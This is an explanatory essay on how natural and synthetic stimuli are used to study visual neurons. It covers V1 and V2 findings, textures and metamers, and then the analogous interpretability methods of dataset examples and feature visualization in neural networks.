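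Rust and Movshon could fit either mechanism into their new standard model, but that model did not predict the effect. The researchers found it by showing natural images, then used artificial ones to identify its cause.

### Natural surroundings make responses sparser

The patches in that experiment were only slightly larger than the cells' receptive fields. In work from 2000 and 2002, William Vinje and Jack Gallant studied how the rest of the scene affects V1 neurons. Olshausen uses their work to argue for natural context in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* Vinje and Gallant recorded from V1 neurons while playing films that imitated how the view changes as the eyes move over a scene. The films covered either the receptive field alone or an area two, three or four times its diameter.

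One of their neurons carried 13.1 bits of information per second about the small film, at 0.18 bits per spike. With the film at four times the diameter, it carried 28.4 bits per second at 0.67 bits per spike. These figures imply average rates of about 73 and 42 spikes per second, so the neuron conveyed more than twice as much information per second while firing far less. The larger film suppressed many responses and strengthened some others, especially those at the start of a new view, which made the neuron more selective, responding to fewer moments of the film.

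Across the recorded neurons, information per spike was 1.85 times as high with the largest film as with the smallest, and information per second also rose a little on average. This matters for the claim about sparseness because a surround that only silenced neurons would make responses rarer but lose information about the scene.

Physiologists already knew that the surround suppresses V1 neurons. In 1992, James Knierim and David Van Essen placed artificial textures around a single oriented element, which reduced the responses of 122 cells by 34% on average. But we can't use that average to predict which responses to a real scene will be suppressed. Olshausen considers the sparser responses hard to predict from the earlier experiments, and notes that nobody can try every possible arrangement of surrounding bars. Natural films at least sample the arrangements that animals encounter.

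### Five problems with the accepted view of V1

Context is one of five problems that Olshausen and Field found in the accepted view of V1. Olshausen summarizes them in the review by Carandini and colleagues and in his slides.

- Researchers record from a biased sample of neurons, because a single electrode tends to find cells with large spikes and high firing rates. Estimates based on the brain's energy use put average activity in primate cortex at around one spike a second, but many studies report much higher rates even without a stimulus.
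- The stimuli are biased too. Spots, gratings and white noise suit linear systems, and other test patterns reflect what experimenters already believed neurons should prefer.
- Theories suffer from pressure to tell a tidy story. The division into simple and complex cells may partly result from how researchers analyse the data, and V1 may help the brain to infer three-dimensional surfaces instead of just marking edges.
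- Neurons depend on one another. The LGN provides less than 5% of the excitatory input in layer 4 of V1, and between 60% and 80% of the variance in a neuron's responses there depends on other sources.
- Models predict responses to natural scenes poorly, a problem that Olshausen and Field call "ecological deviance". The models of the time typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance.

Olshausen thinks how the models fail is as informative as how well they score. In the LGN, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of activity and mostly gets its size wrong, which gain control can often correct. In V1, models miss some responses entirely and predict others that never occur. This partly answers the suggestion that known mechanisms explain the poor fits, because gain control works by division, which can shrink a response but can't produce one in a neuron that has no drive. However, extra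 filters could supply the missing drive, and Rust and Movshon include them in their model.

### Is 85% of V1 unexplained?

Olshausen and Field combined two of the problems into a single figure. Olshausen estimates that experimenters miss 5–10% of V1 neurons because their spikes are small, 5–10% because they do not respond to the test stimuli, and 50–60% because they fire too rarely. Allowing for some overlap, he concludes that researchers have adequately sampled about 40% of the population. Models explain 30% to 40% of the variance in those cells, so

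share explained = 0.4 × (0.3 to 0.4) = 0.12 to 0.16

and between 84% and 88% remains unexplained, or roughly 85%.

The multiplication counts the neurons that nobody has sampled as entirely unexplained. If models predicted them as well as the sampled ones, the unexplained share would fall to 60–70%. Olshausen and Field warn that the quiet neurons might follow different rules, but they have no evidence of this.

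The size of the missing population is also uncertain. Olshausen illustrates the problem with an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which most neurons fire slowly and a few fire fast. If the average is one spike a second and experimenters overlook every neuron below 0.8 spikes a second, they miss 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%, of the neurons. With an average of four spikes a second, which he also plots, the same cutoff misses only 18%.

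Counting every neuron equally is another choice. If firing rates follow an exponential distribution, the most active 40% of neurons fire about 77% of the spikes, so weighting neurons by their spikes would almost double the sampled neurons' share. A supporter of sparse coding could reply that a spike from a quiet neuron carries more information than one from a busy neuron.

The share of variance a model explains also depends on whether the total includes noise. Carandini and colleagues report that one V1 model explained about 20% of the total variance during simulated natural vision, and that a related model explained about 40% of the explainable variance, which excludes noise. More recent models do better. The three-layer network of Burg and colleagues reached 52.3%, although its images were briefly flashed, and responses to them may be easier to predict than responses to films.

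| Assumption | Share explained | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field's estimate | 12–16% | 84–88% |
| Unsampled neurons are equally predictable | 30–40% | 60–70% |
| Neurons count in proportion to their spikes | 23–31% | 69–77% |
| Models explain 52.3% in sampled neurons | 21% | 79% |

All four versions leave more than half of V1's activity unexplained, so the broad conclusion is better supported than the figure of 85%. But 60 of those 85 percentage points come from neurons that researchers have not sampled, which has little to do with the choice of stimuli. Olshausen's remedy for this is different recording equipment, such as permanently implanted electrodes. Natural images could help directly only with the neurons that did not respond to the usual test stimuli and with the unexplained variance in the sampled neurons.

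David Tolhurst, who wrote the section on simple cells in the same review, denies that unexplained variance implies ignorance. He reports that a linear model captured the gist of simple cells' responses to static photographs, with a correlation of 0.73 in the best case. He thinks the remaining errors are a problem for modellers who want a few lines of elegant code, but no reason to expect the cells to behave dramatically differently.

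### Cells that detect moving objects

The retina provides a clearer case of a stimulus that hid what a neuron does. Eyes are never still, so the whole image constantly drifts across the retina. Some ganglion cells, called object-motion-sensitive cells, don't respond to this shared motion but fire when a patch of the image moves differently from its background, as when an animal moves through a scene.

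Tim Gollisch and Markus Meister pointed out in a 2010 review that these cells look ordinary under white noise. NeuWrite West's *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed* quotes the review at length. The pixels of white noise change independently, so a patch and its background never move as two separate wholes, however long the recording lasts. Gollisch and Meister recall that an early generation of researchers looked for cells suited to particular tasks, such as detecting insects. A later generation tested the retina systematically with sine waves and white noise, and every receptive field seemed to have the same centre and surround. This made it easy to conclude that interesting visual computations happened later in the brain.

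Photographs did not solve the problem either. Researchers needed the idea that animals benefit from separating the motion of objects from the motion of their own eyes, and then a controlled stimulus to test it. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop* describes how Ölveczky and colleagues proposed a circuit for these ganglion cells. Many small subunits in the centre of the receptive field respond to local motion, and each passes on only excitation, so their signals do not cancel. Motion in the surround drives fast inhibition through amacrine cells, which carry signals sideways across the retina. When the whole image moves, excitation and inhibition arrive together and the ganglion cell does not fire. When only the object moves, the inhibition does not arrive at the same time as the excitation, and the cell fires. Baccus and colleagues later compared how the retina's interneurons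 respond to global and differential motion, and found amacrine cells with the right properties to supply the inhibition.

Work in mice has since identified more of the circuit. Kim, Soto and Kerschensteiner (2015), in *An excitatory amacrine cell detects object motion and provides feature-selective input*, recorded from a type of amacrine cell that is sensitive to object motion and excites the W3 ganglion cell, the most abundant ganglion cell in mice. Jo, Deniz and colleagues (2023), in *Modular interneuron circuits control motion sensitivity in the mouse retina*, explained why a second ganglion cell, HD2p, is not sensitive to object motion. One type of amacrine cell inhibits HD2p during local motion, and another, TH2, inhibits it during global motion. The W3 cell receives no input from the type active during local motion, so it can respond when an object moves on its own.

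In *Population-level geometric filtering generates motion-coherence selectivity in the retina*, Ramakrishna, Jo and colleagues (2026) used electron microscopy, imaging and modelling to find out how TH2 cells distinguish the two kinds of motion. Each cell has a dense tangle of branches near its centre and sparse branches that radiate outwards. The inner branches process signals locally, while the outer ones combine signals over hundreds of micrometres, far enough to detect motion shared across a large area of the image.

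## The case for synthetic stimuli with natural structure

Researchers found object-motion-sensitive cells using a controlled pattern with one feature of natural scenes, a patch moving against its background. Some vision scientists use this combination as a general method, constructing images that have some of the structure of real scenes but whose properties they can set or measure.

Victor gives the broadest argument for this approach. He thinks both camps want to learn how a system behaves over a wide range of inputs while its normal physiological mechanisms are at work. The 2005 debate partly supports this. Rust and Movshon agreed that models must eventually predict responses to natural scenes, and Felsen and his colleagues needed artificial images to trace the effect they had found with natural ones. In Victor's view, the dispute continues because scientists know so little about the mathematics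 of natural images. They know exactly which properties make a grating useful as a probe, but they have worked out only a few of the properties that a photograph gets from the physical processes that produced it.

### The oscillating spring

Victor supports this view with a thought experiment. Imagine a vision scientist at a time when polynomials, such as 3t² + 2t, are the only standard functions. The scientist has to describe a film of a weight bouncing on a spring. The spring pulls the weight back in proportion to its displacement x, so the acceleration is

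x″ = −m²x

where the constant m depends on the spring and the weight. The scientist can calculate the path numerically, but no polynomial describes it, and the result looks like an awkward curve with no formula.

The equation still reveals useful facts about the curve. One is orthogonality: the product of two such motions with different frequencies averages to zero over time. To see why, take a second weight with y″ = −n²y. The two equations give

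(n² − m²)xy = x″y − xy″ = (x′y − xy′)′

Over a period that returns both weights to their starting positions and speeds, x′y − xy′ returns to its starting value, so its rate of change averages to zero. If m and n differ, the average of xy must also be zero. This proof doesn't require a formula for x or y. The solutions are the sines and cosines, which are now among the basic tools of analysis, and Victor hopes natural images will one day seem just as manageable.

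The power spectrum of natural images already fits the analogy. Victor's argument about stepping forward into a scene yields the 1/f² spectrum without a formula for any image. A variant of the argument yields a 1/f³ spectrum for mammograms, in which partly transparent objects fill the space and the viewing distance is fixed.

In other respects the analogy is weak. One known equation governs the spring, whereas Victor concedes that several kinds of process, acting at several scales, produce natural scenes and that nobody fully understands them. The power spectrum is also only a modest success, since it omits edges and contours. Much of the value of sine waves in physiology comes from the simple way linear systems respond to them. A complete mathematical description of photographs might not relate so simply to what a V4 neuron computes.

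Victor's best evidence that a compact description is possible comes from textures. He cites 2026 work by Wakita and Motoyoshi in which as few as 16 variables captured a wide range of natural textures. Whole scenes may need many more.

Experimenters can proceed without the full theory by generating images from rules simpler than nature's. Victor's laboratory makes textures that obey chosen local rules and are otherwise as random as possible. If an observer can tell such a texture from plain noise, the difference must come from the chosen rules and their consequences, because the image contains no other regularity.

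### How to synthesize a texture from a photograph

Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli published the best-known procedure for naturalistic textures in 2000. Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, describe how it works:

1. A program passes a photograph of, say, pebbles through filters with four orientations at each of four scales. Each filter gives two outputs at every position. The linear output resembles the response of a simple cell. The magnitude, which is the square root of the summed squares of two shifted filters, resembles that of a complex cell.
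2. The program multiplies pairs of outputs and averages each product over the whole image. It pairs magnitudes from nearby positions, from different orientations and from different scales. It also pairs linear outputs from nearby positions, and compares linear outputs at one scale with those at the next coarser scale after adjusting their phase.
3. It adds some simpler measurements, including the average magnitude for each filter and the shape of the distribution of pixel brightness.
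4. It applies the same measurements to an image of white noise and adjusts the pixels repeatedly until the results match those from the photograph.

The averaged products depend on whether strong responses occur in the same places. Suppose a fine filter and a coarse filter each have a magnitude of 4 at one of two positions and 0 at the other. The average squared magnitude of each filter is 8 whether or not their strong responses fall at the same position, so the power is the same. The average product is (4 × 4 + 0 × 0)/2 = 8 if the strong responses fall at the same position, as they do at a sharp edge, and (4 × 0 + 0 × 4)/2 = 0 if they fall at different positions. The correlations therefore contain some of the information that the power spectrum lacks.

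Each new sample of noise gives a different image with the same statistics, so one photograph yields a family of textures. For comparison, researchers randomize the phases of each texture, which produces noise with the same orientations and spatial frequencies but without the correlations between magnitudes. If a neuron responds more to the texture than to this noise, its preference for a particular orientation or spatial frequency can't explain the difference.

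### Textures that separate V2 from V1

Physiologists had struggled to say what V2 adds to V1, because gratings, angles and curves mostly produced similar responses in the two areas. In 2013 Jeremy Freeman, Corey Ziemba and three colleagues tried the textures instead. The colleagues included Movshon, who had co-written *In praise of artifice*.

They recorded from 102 V1 neurons and 103 V2 neurons in anaesthetized macaques. The stimuli came from 15 texture families, with 15 textures and 15 matched noise images from each, and every image appeared 20 times for a tenth of a second. The researchers scored each neuron with a modulation index:

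M = (response to texture − response to noise) / (response to texture + response to noise)

The average index stayed near zero in V1 for most of the response, but in V2 it rose soon after the response began. 63% of V2 neurons and 15% of V1 neurons responded significantly more to the textures. People find some texture families easier to tell from noise than others, and these differences correlated with the modulation of V2 neurons (r = 0.62) but not significantly with that of V1 neurons (r = 0.21).

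Earlier researchers compared ordinary photographs with phase-randomized versions without reporting this difference between the areas. Freeman and colleagues suggested that objects and scenes obscure it, because their structure varies from place to place and mainly drives later areas that respond to objects. A texture has the same statistics everywhere, so a neuron receives them wherever its receptive field lies. Textures, as an intermediate stimulus, revealed a difference between the areas that experiments with gratings and photographs had not.

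In 2018 Ziemba and colleagues varied the size of the textures while recording from 42 V2 neurons. The average index was 0.08 when the image just covered the receptive field and 0.18 at the largest size, although the image inside the receptive field had not changed. The index rose partly because the surround suppressed V2 neurons less when it contained texture than when it contained noise. The averages that define a texture therefore affect V2 neurons over an area larger than the receptive field measured with gratings.

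The effect was smaller in awake animals. Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, recorded from two monkeys, using the five texture families that had affected V2 most in 2013. The average index was 0.01 across 280 V1 neurons and 0.09 across 442 V2 neurons, compared with 0.22 in V2 under anaesthesia. An index of 0.22 means about 56% more spikes for texture than for noise, and 0.09 means about 20% more. The drop may partly reflect this choice of textures, because families picked for an unusually large effect tend to show a smaller one when tested again. The difference between V1 and V2 was still highly significant.

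The same monkeys had to judge whether an image was closer to texture or to noise. An average V2 neuron was about ten times less sensitive than the animal, and an average V1 neuron was 18 times less sensitive. Part of this gap may come from the test images, which the researchers could not tailor closely to each neuron. When the image was exactly halfway between texture and noise, V1 and V2 activity both predicted one monkey's choices, but neither predicted the other monkey's. Ziemba and colleagues conclude that the signals behind texture perception probably continue to develop beyond V2.

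The textures therefore show that V2 is sensitive to certain correlations, but not how it computes them. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* describes a model in which V2 cells simply add up weighted inputs from V1. The model reproduced the preference for textures. Its indices were higher than those of the 2013 recordings, which may be partly because it was tested on 97 texture families instead of 15.

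### Motion clouds and rendered scenes

A texture from the Portilla and Simoncelli method matches hundreds of statistics at once, which makes it hard to vary them one by one. Motion clouds lack most of this natural structure but have a few simple controls. They are drifting textures with random phases, and the experimenter sets their average orientation and spatial frequency, how widely each varies, and the drift speed.

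In *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception*, Balla, Nabbefeld and colleagues (2025) used motion clouds to test which kind of variety makes natural scenes effective stimuli. They showed awake mice clouds with orientation bandwidths of 5°, 25° and 45°, the widest chosen to match natural images. The share of V1 neurons that responded rose from 11% to 15% and then 21%. Averaged over recording sessions, the widest clouds activated 2.2 times as many neurons as the narrowest. Widening the range of spatial frequencies a hundredfold did not significantly increase the number of neurons activated.

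Even neurons that responded to all three bandwidths responded more strongly to the widest, so the effect can't be explained only by a wider range of orientations including the favourites of more neurons. Balla and colleagues attribute it mainly to weaker suppression from the surround, and further recordings linked the stronger responses to weaker suppression in individual neurons. This experiment would have been difficult with photographs, because their orientation and spatial frequency vary together with everything else. But motion clouds have no edges, so they can't explain the extra sensitivity that Felsen and his colleagues found in complex cells.

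Computer graphics lets experimenters control the scene itself. At the Vision Sciences Society's 2016 symposium, David Brainard explained why he uses physically accurate simulations to study the perceived colour of objects. The experimenter specifies the objects and the lights, and the program computes the image that would reach the eye. A surface that reflects 80% of the light in a dim room may send the same amount to the eye as one that reflects 20% in a bright room. The two surfaces would have equal pixel values, but the experimenter knows how much light each one reflects and can change the lighting without changing the surfaces.

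But moving one lamp in a rendered scene can change the brightness, edges and contrast of the whole picture, so rendered scenes suit questions about how people perceive surfaces and lighting better than questions about which image statistic drives a neuron. Fleming, at the same symposium, valued the exact record of shape, motion and light paths that simulations provide. He also warned that the phenomena remain very complex, and that researchers lacked good methods for connecting what people can tell apart with how things look to them. Graphics have improved since he spoke in 2016, but better graphics do not remove either difficulty.

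### Metamers

Metamers are images or lights that differ physically but look identical. In the classic colour examples, a single wavelength can look the same as a mixture of others because both produce the same responses in the three types of cone. Scientists inferred from such matches that colour vision reduces light to three quantities, more than a century before physiologists found the three cone types.

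Researchers can now compute metamers for a model of vision. They take a photograph, record the model's responses to it, and adjust another image until the model gives the same responses. The procedure fixes everything the model represents and lets the rest of the image vary. If people can tell the two images apart, their visual system must keep information that the model discards.

*Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to models that average image properties over windows that grow with distance from the centre of gaze, as receptive fields do. With a scaling of 0.1, a window 10° from the centre is 1° wide. The critical scaling, the largest at which people can't see a difference, estimates how coarsely vision averages a property. It was about 0.016 for brightness and 0.06 for spectral energy (the strength of the stripes at each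 orientation and scale), so people notice changes in brightness over much smaller areas than changes in spectral energy.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested artificial networks in a similar way. They adjusted white noise until a network's activations at a chosen stage matched those for a photograph. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. They easily recognized images matched at early stages but did little better than chance on those matched at the last stages, even though the network still classified them correctly. This mismatch between people and networks, which natural photographs alone had not exposed, appeared in all ten visual networks in the main tests, including several that ranked near the top of a benchmark for predicting brain responses.

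Broderick and Jenelle Feather made a general case for such methods in *Model-optimized stimuli* (2025), a Vision Sciences Society symposium they organized. They noted the familiar drawbacks of both simple and natural stimuli, and argued that stimuli computed from a model can be complex and still test a definite hypothesis. The same methods can also produce stimuli that distinguish between models that predict existing recordings about equally well, or that drive a particular neuron strongly.

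### Does the choice of statistics decide the result?

Researchers choose which properties the textures, clouds and metamers preserve. If a neuron responds to a property they leave out, the experiment may never reveal it. In the texture experiments, for example, the program averages every statistic over the whole image, so it can preserve the roughness of bark but not the outline of a particular tree. We therefore learn little from these experiments about how neurons respond to outlines.

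Metamers are a direct example of this danger. In 2011 Freeman and Simoncelli reported that people could not distinguish images matched for texture statistics at a scaling of about 0.5, close to the scaling of receptive fields in V2. Many researchers took this as evidence that V2 limits what people see away from the centre of gaze. But the participants had compared synthesized images only with one another. That test was too lenient, because two synthesized images can look alike without looking like the original photograph, just as two white-noise images look alike without looking like a landscape. In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) also showed people the original photographs, which they could easily tell from images synthesized at 0.5. The critical scaling fell to 0.36 for photographs dominated by textures such as grass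 or gravel, and to 0.22 for those with objects, faces or buildings.

The image from which the synthesis starts matters as well. Broderick and colleagues obtained four different values for the spectral energy model:

| Images compared | Starting image | Critical scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and synthesized image | White noise | 0.065 |
| Photograph and synthesized image | Another photograph | 0.068 |
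| Two synthesized images | Another photograph | 0.114 |
| Two synthesized images | White noise | 0.252 |

The estimates differ almost fourfold, even though every row uses the same model. When the program starts from white noise, it reaches only a small, unrepresentative group of the possible metamers, which people find hard to tell apart. The values for photographic starting images come from a single participant, one of the researchers, so their exact size is uncertain. Broderick and colleagues recommend looking for the smallest critical scaling across starting images, because a model fails if people can tell any of its metamers apart.

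The choice of model has a comparable effect. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) built models that predict human brain scans from the features of 80 image-recognition networks in 15 families. They then made images that preserved one family's predictions and tested them on the other families. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the typical difference between predictions for two unrelated photographs, the average error was 0.087 within the family and 0.413 in the others. The models had all learned to predict the same brain scans, but they differed in which image changes affected their predictions. Image generators also introduce assumptions. Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce told the 2025 Vision Sciences Society symposium that advanced generators can make neurons seem to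 respond to more complex features than they do.

Gratings and white noise also limit what an experimenter can find, so the same objection applies to them. A collection of photographs reflects choices too, but nobody can list all the properties it contains. Synthetic stimuli at least make the choice explicit, and experimenters can test it by comparing the synthetic images with the original photographs. Wallis and colleagues did this and found that people could tell the images apart, so the texture statistics leave out something people can see. Their experiment did not identify the missing property, but they suspect that it involves the way vision divides a scene into objects and surfaces. Testing this would require images that change the division while keeping the local texture statistics the same.

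## Dataset examples and optimized images in interpretability

Interpretability researchers usually start from a unit and look for the inputs that activate it most strongly. They rarely start by choosing which image statistics to preserve. Much of this work uses InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet.

### Ranking a dataset

Finding dataset examples takes three steps:

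1. Run every item in the dataset through the network and record the unit's activation.
2. Sort the items by activation.
3. Look at the top items and work out what they have in common.

A channel has a separate activation at each position in an image, so researchers often take the highest one and crop the photograph to the area that produced it. A single pass through the dataset is enough to rank the items for every unit. The method needs only activations, so it works the same way for photographs, text and sound.

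The last step relies on judgement. If the top ten crops all show clocks, the unit may respond to clocks, to numerals or to round outlines, and the researcher can't tell which from the ranking.

### Computing an image from noise

Feature visualization is also known as activation maximization. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, described the version that later studies mostly use. A program starts with an image x of random noise and calculates the gradient of the unit's activation a(x). The gradient lists, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. The program changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the calculation on the new image. In practice it climbs a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty for images with unwanted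 properties. Each step is

x_new = x + η(∇a(x) − ∇R(x))

where ∇ stands for the gradient and η sets the size of the step. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps per image.

For the three-pixel model neuron with weights −1, 2 and −1, the gradient of the response before the threshold is (−1, 2, −1) for every image. Without a penalty, the procedure brightens the middle pixel and darkens the outer ones until they reach the limits of the display. The penalty R = ½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) grows as pixel values move away from zero, and its gradient is (x₁, x₂, x₃). The climb stops when the two gradients are equal, at the image (−1, 2, −1), which is a picture of the receptive field. A unit deep in a network has no single set of weights on the pixels, so its gradient changes from step to step and the program has to find the image by climbing.

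The program can also maximize the average activation of a whole channel or the network's score for a category such as "dog". Olah and colleagues got better images by raising a category's raw score than by raising the probability the network assigns to it. The usual explanation is that the program can raise a probability just by making the other categories less likely.

### Penalties and transformations

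Optimizing an image without penalties usually fills it with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. They don't fully understand the patterns, but they trace part of the problem to layers that skip pixels or merge neighbouring values. These layers give some pixels larger gradients than others, in a checkerboard arrangement.

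Researchers can suppress the patterns in several ways, such as penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image slightly at each step. These methods also weaken fine detail, such as edges, that the unit really does respond to. In the three-pixel example, adding ½(x₂ − x₁)² + ½(x₃ − x₂)² to the penalty shrinks the best image to (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25), a quarter of its former contrast. The same addition would not change the best image for a unit with weights (1, 1, 1), which responds to uniform light.

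Another way is to transform the image at random before each optimization step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A checkerboard of single pixels becomes its own negative when shifted by one pixel. If the checkerboard activates the unit in only one alignment, some steps strengthen it and others weaken it, so it never builds up. A curve can build up because small shifts and rotations change it little.

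The strongest constraint is a learned prior, a second network trained to generate realistic images. The program searches only among images this generator can make. The results look most like photographs, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator.

Olah and colleagues also had their program adjust the strengths of the gratings that make up the image, instead of individual pixels. They scaled these strengths so that all frequencies have equal energy in the data. Photographs have much more power at low frequencies, so this scaling favours coarse structure over fine noise. The program also accounts for how colours vary together in the training photographs. The procedure therefore uses some statistics of natural images even when it starts from noise. The researchers could not tell whether these changes only speed up the search or also affect its result.

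These options differ in how tightly they constrain the search. An unconstrained search produces noise-like patterns, and a search restricted to existing photographs amounts to ranking a dataset. According to Olah and colleagues, loosely constrained images have less to do with the network's real inputs, while realistic ones can bring back misleading correlations.

### The case for optimized images

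Olah and colleagues' main argument is that optimization separates what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. For example, photographs with strong curves often show clocks, which have numerals. If a unit responds to the curves but not the numerals, optimizing an image from noise to activate that unit produces only the curve.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives the strongest form of the argument for optimized images, which is that every pixel that differs from the starting noise differs because the change made the unit activate more strongly. This is strictly true only of optimization without penalties, because penalties also change pixels. Similarly, if a generator can draw only whole dogs, it will add ears to the image for a unit that responds to fur. Even perfect optimization finds just one way to activate the unit, which does not rule out others. The argument is strongest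 for lightly constrained images, and researchers can also test causes directly by editing inputs.

Researchers can also use optimization to study cases that a dataset may not contain. Olah and colleagues optimized an image to maximize the summed activation of two units, one for black-and-white images and one for mosaics, and got a black-and-white mosaic. They could also ask how a given picture would have to change to activate one more unit.

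### The case for dataset examples

Defenders of dataset examples reply that a unit's function is to respond to the inputs the network actually receives. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) use both methods in *Curve Detectors*, but they see no substitute for looking at a unit's responses to real images if the aim is to understand its behaviour in practice. They describe a unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 that appears to detect upward-facing curves but has a confusing secondary response at two other angles. Dataset examples showed that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

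Dataset examples also vary in ways that a single optimized image doesn't. For one InceptionV1 unit, the optimized image contained eyes and downward curves, so the unit seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. Its dataset examples included a spoon coloured and textured like dog fur, which suggested that the fur mattered more than the head. Researchers can also look at examples from any part of the activation ranking, whereas optimization generally yields one extreme. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, list the related criticism that an optimized image may hide a pattern that produces 70% of the maximum activation. In their experiments, people also predicted activations better from dataset examples than from optimized images.

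Olah and colleagues, who acknowledge this advantage, tried to get variety from optimization too. Their program computes several images together and rewards them for differing from one another. To compare two images, it first summarizes each one by a table of numbers

Gᵢⱼ = Σ (response of channel i) × (response of channel j)

where the sum runs over all positions in the image. Like the averaged products in Portilla and Simoncelli's textures, these numbers record which channels respond in the same places. The program treats each table as a long list of numbers and penalizes pairs of images whose lists point in similar directions.

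For the fur unit, this produced some images without eyes and one with upward curves, which is consistent with the spoon example. However, pushing the images to differ can also add details unrelated to the unit, such as eyes.

The variety of images that activate a unit sometimes shows that the unit has no single meaning. One InceptionV1 unit responded to cats' faces, foxes' faces and car bodies. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that single units may be the wrong parts of a network to interpret.

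### Sparse autoencoder features

Many researchers now study features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls these autoencoders a central tool and lists feature visualization among the "traditional approaches" for vision models. Researchers usually explain these features with dataset examples.

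Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, shows the procedure on a network that classifies photographs of aircraft. The network's last stage before classification divides each image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describes each patch with 768 numbers. The autoencoder converts these into 8,192 features z, then tries to reconstruct the original numbers from them. Training minimizes

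(reconstruction error) + 0.01 × (average size of z)

which has the same two parts as the sparse-coding cost that Olshausen wrote for V1.

Sharma then ranked all the patches in the test images by each feature's activation and kept the top 50. The test set was a tenth of a 10,000-image collection, or about 49,000 patches, so these examples are the top 0.1%. One feature mostly picked out the struts between the wings of biplanes. Another picked out rear landing gear and sometimes the area around an engine, always on a Boeing 737. It is hard to tell from the top patches alone whether this feature represents landing gear, 737s or a mixture. Sharma therefore blurred patches and switched off features to see how the classification changed.

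A program can optimize images for a sparse autoencoder's features in a vision model, since it can calculate a gradient for a feature as it does for any other unit. But ranking image patches takes much less computation. Optimizing one image for each of 8,192 features, at 2,560 steps per image, would require about 21 million passes through the network, whereas ranking the patches for every feature requires only one pass for each of the 1,000 test images. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders heavily on language models, where optimization has a more basic problem.

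### Why text is harder to optimize

Images can be optimized by changing pixels slightly, but words can't be changed gradually in the same way. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A program can adjust these numbers in small steps to increase the unit's activation, as it does with pixels, but the resulting numbers generally won't match any token's embedding.

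Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a unit's activation is the product of the embedding's two numbers. If each number can range from 0 to 1, the embedding that maximizes the activation is (1, 1), with an activation of 1. Neither token has this embedding, and replacing it with the nearest token's embedding would reduce the activation to 0, since both tokens produce 0.

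The program can instead search among real tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 possible ten-token texts, too many to try. The program can replace one token at a time, but that still leaves about 500,000 options at each step. It can use the gradient to choose promising replacements, although the gradient is reliable only for small changes and replacing a token is a large one.

The usual ways of cleaning up optimized images don't work well for text. A photograph shifted by a few pixels shows the same scene, but moving a word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Using another language model as a learned prior can keep the text fluent, but then it is unclear which words come from the unit and which from the prior. Dataset examples avoid these problems because people have already written the text.

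### The curve detector study

In an experiment with gratings, the physiologist changes one property at a time. The counterpart in interpretability is a set of hand-built probes, since neither a dataset ranking nor an optimized image isolates properties this way. Cammarata and colleagues used such probes to study ten units in one layer of InceptionV1 that they believed detected curves of different orientations.

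The researchers began with feature visualization and dataset examples. Feature visualizations of the units always showed curves, even when the optimization rewarded variety. For the dataset examples, the researchers focused on one unit, which was active in 11% of cases, and sampled images from its whole range of activations, not only the strongest. One researcher sorted more than 800 of these images into four groups without seeing the activations: curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves facing a very different way.

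When the unit was strongly active, the image nearly always contained a curve. But strong activation was rare, and the unit was usually only weakly active when it was active at all. The researchers therefore weighted each level of activation by how often it occurred, to estimate how much each category of image contributed to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55%. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, with some evidence: a method for tracing which parts of an image drive a unit revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. The 55% figure alone would not rule out the unit having another function.

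The researchers next plotted tuning curves, which show how a response varies with one controlled quantity. They measured each unit's activation as the orientation of natural images changed. Each unit's response peaked around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response fell, the next unit's rose. Physiologists get similar plots from V1 neurons by rotating a grating.

Photographs don't come with labels for orientation or curvature, so the researchers then drew their own curves and varied both properties. The best drawings activated units up to 24 standard deviations above the average for the dataset. In a plot of the responses by curvature and orientation, the active region was a triangle. Strongly curved lines activated a unit over a wider range of orientations because they contain more curve orientations, which range from none in a straight line to all of them in a circle.

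The researchers used further drawings to test whether the units instead respond to almost any shape with the right orientation. Angles activated a unit when one of their two sides lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. The response grew as the researchers made the corner rounder. Colour made little difference. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which the researchers took as a sign that the units are fragile.

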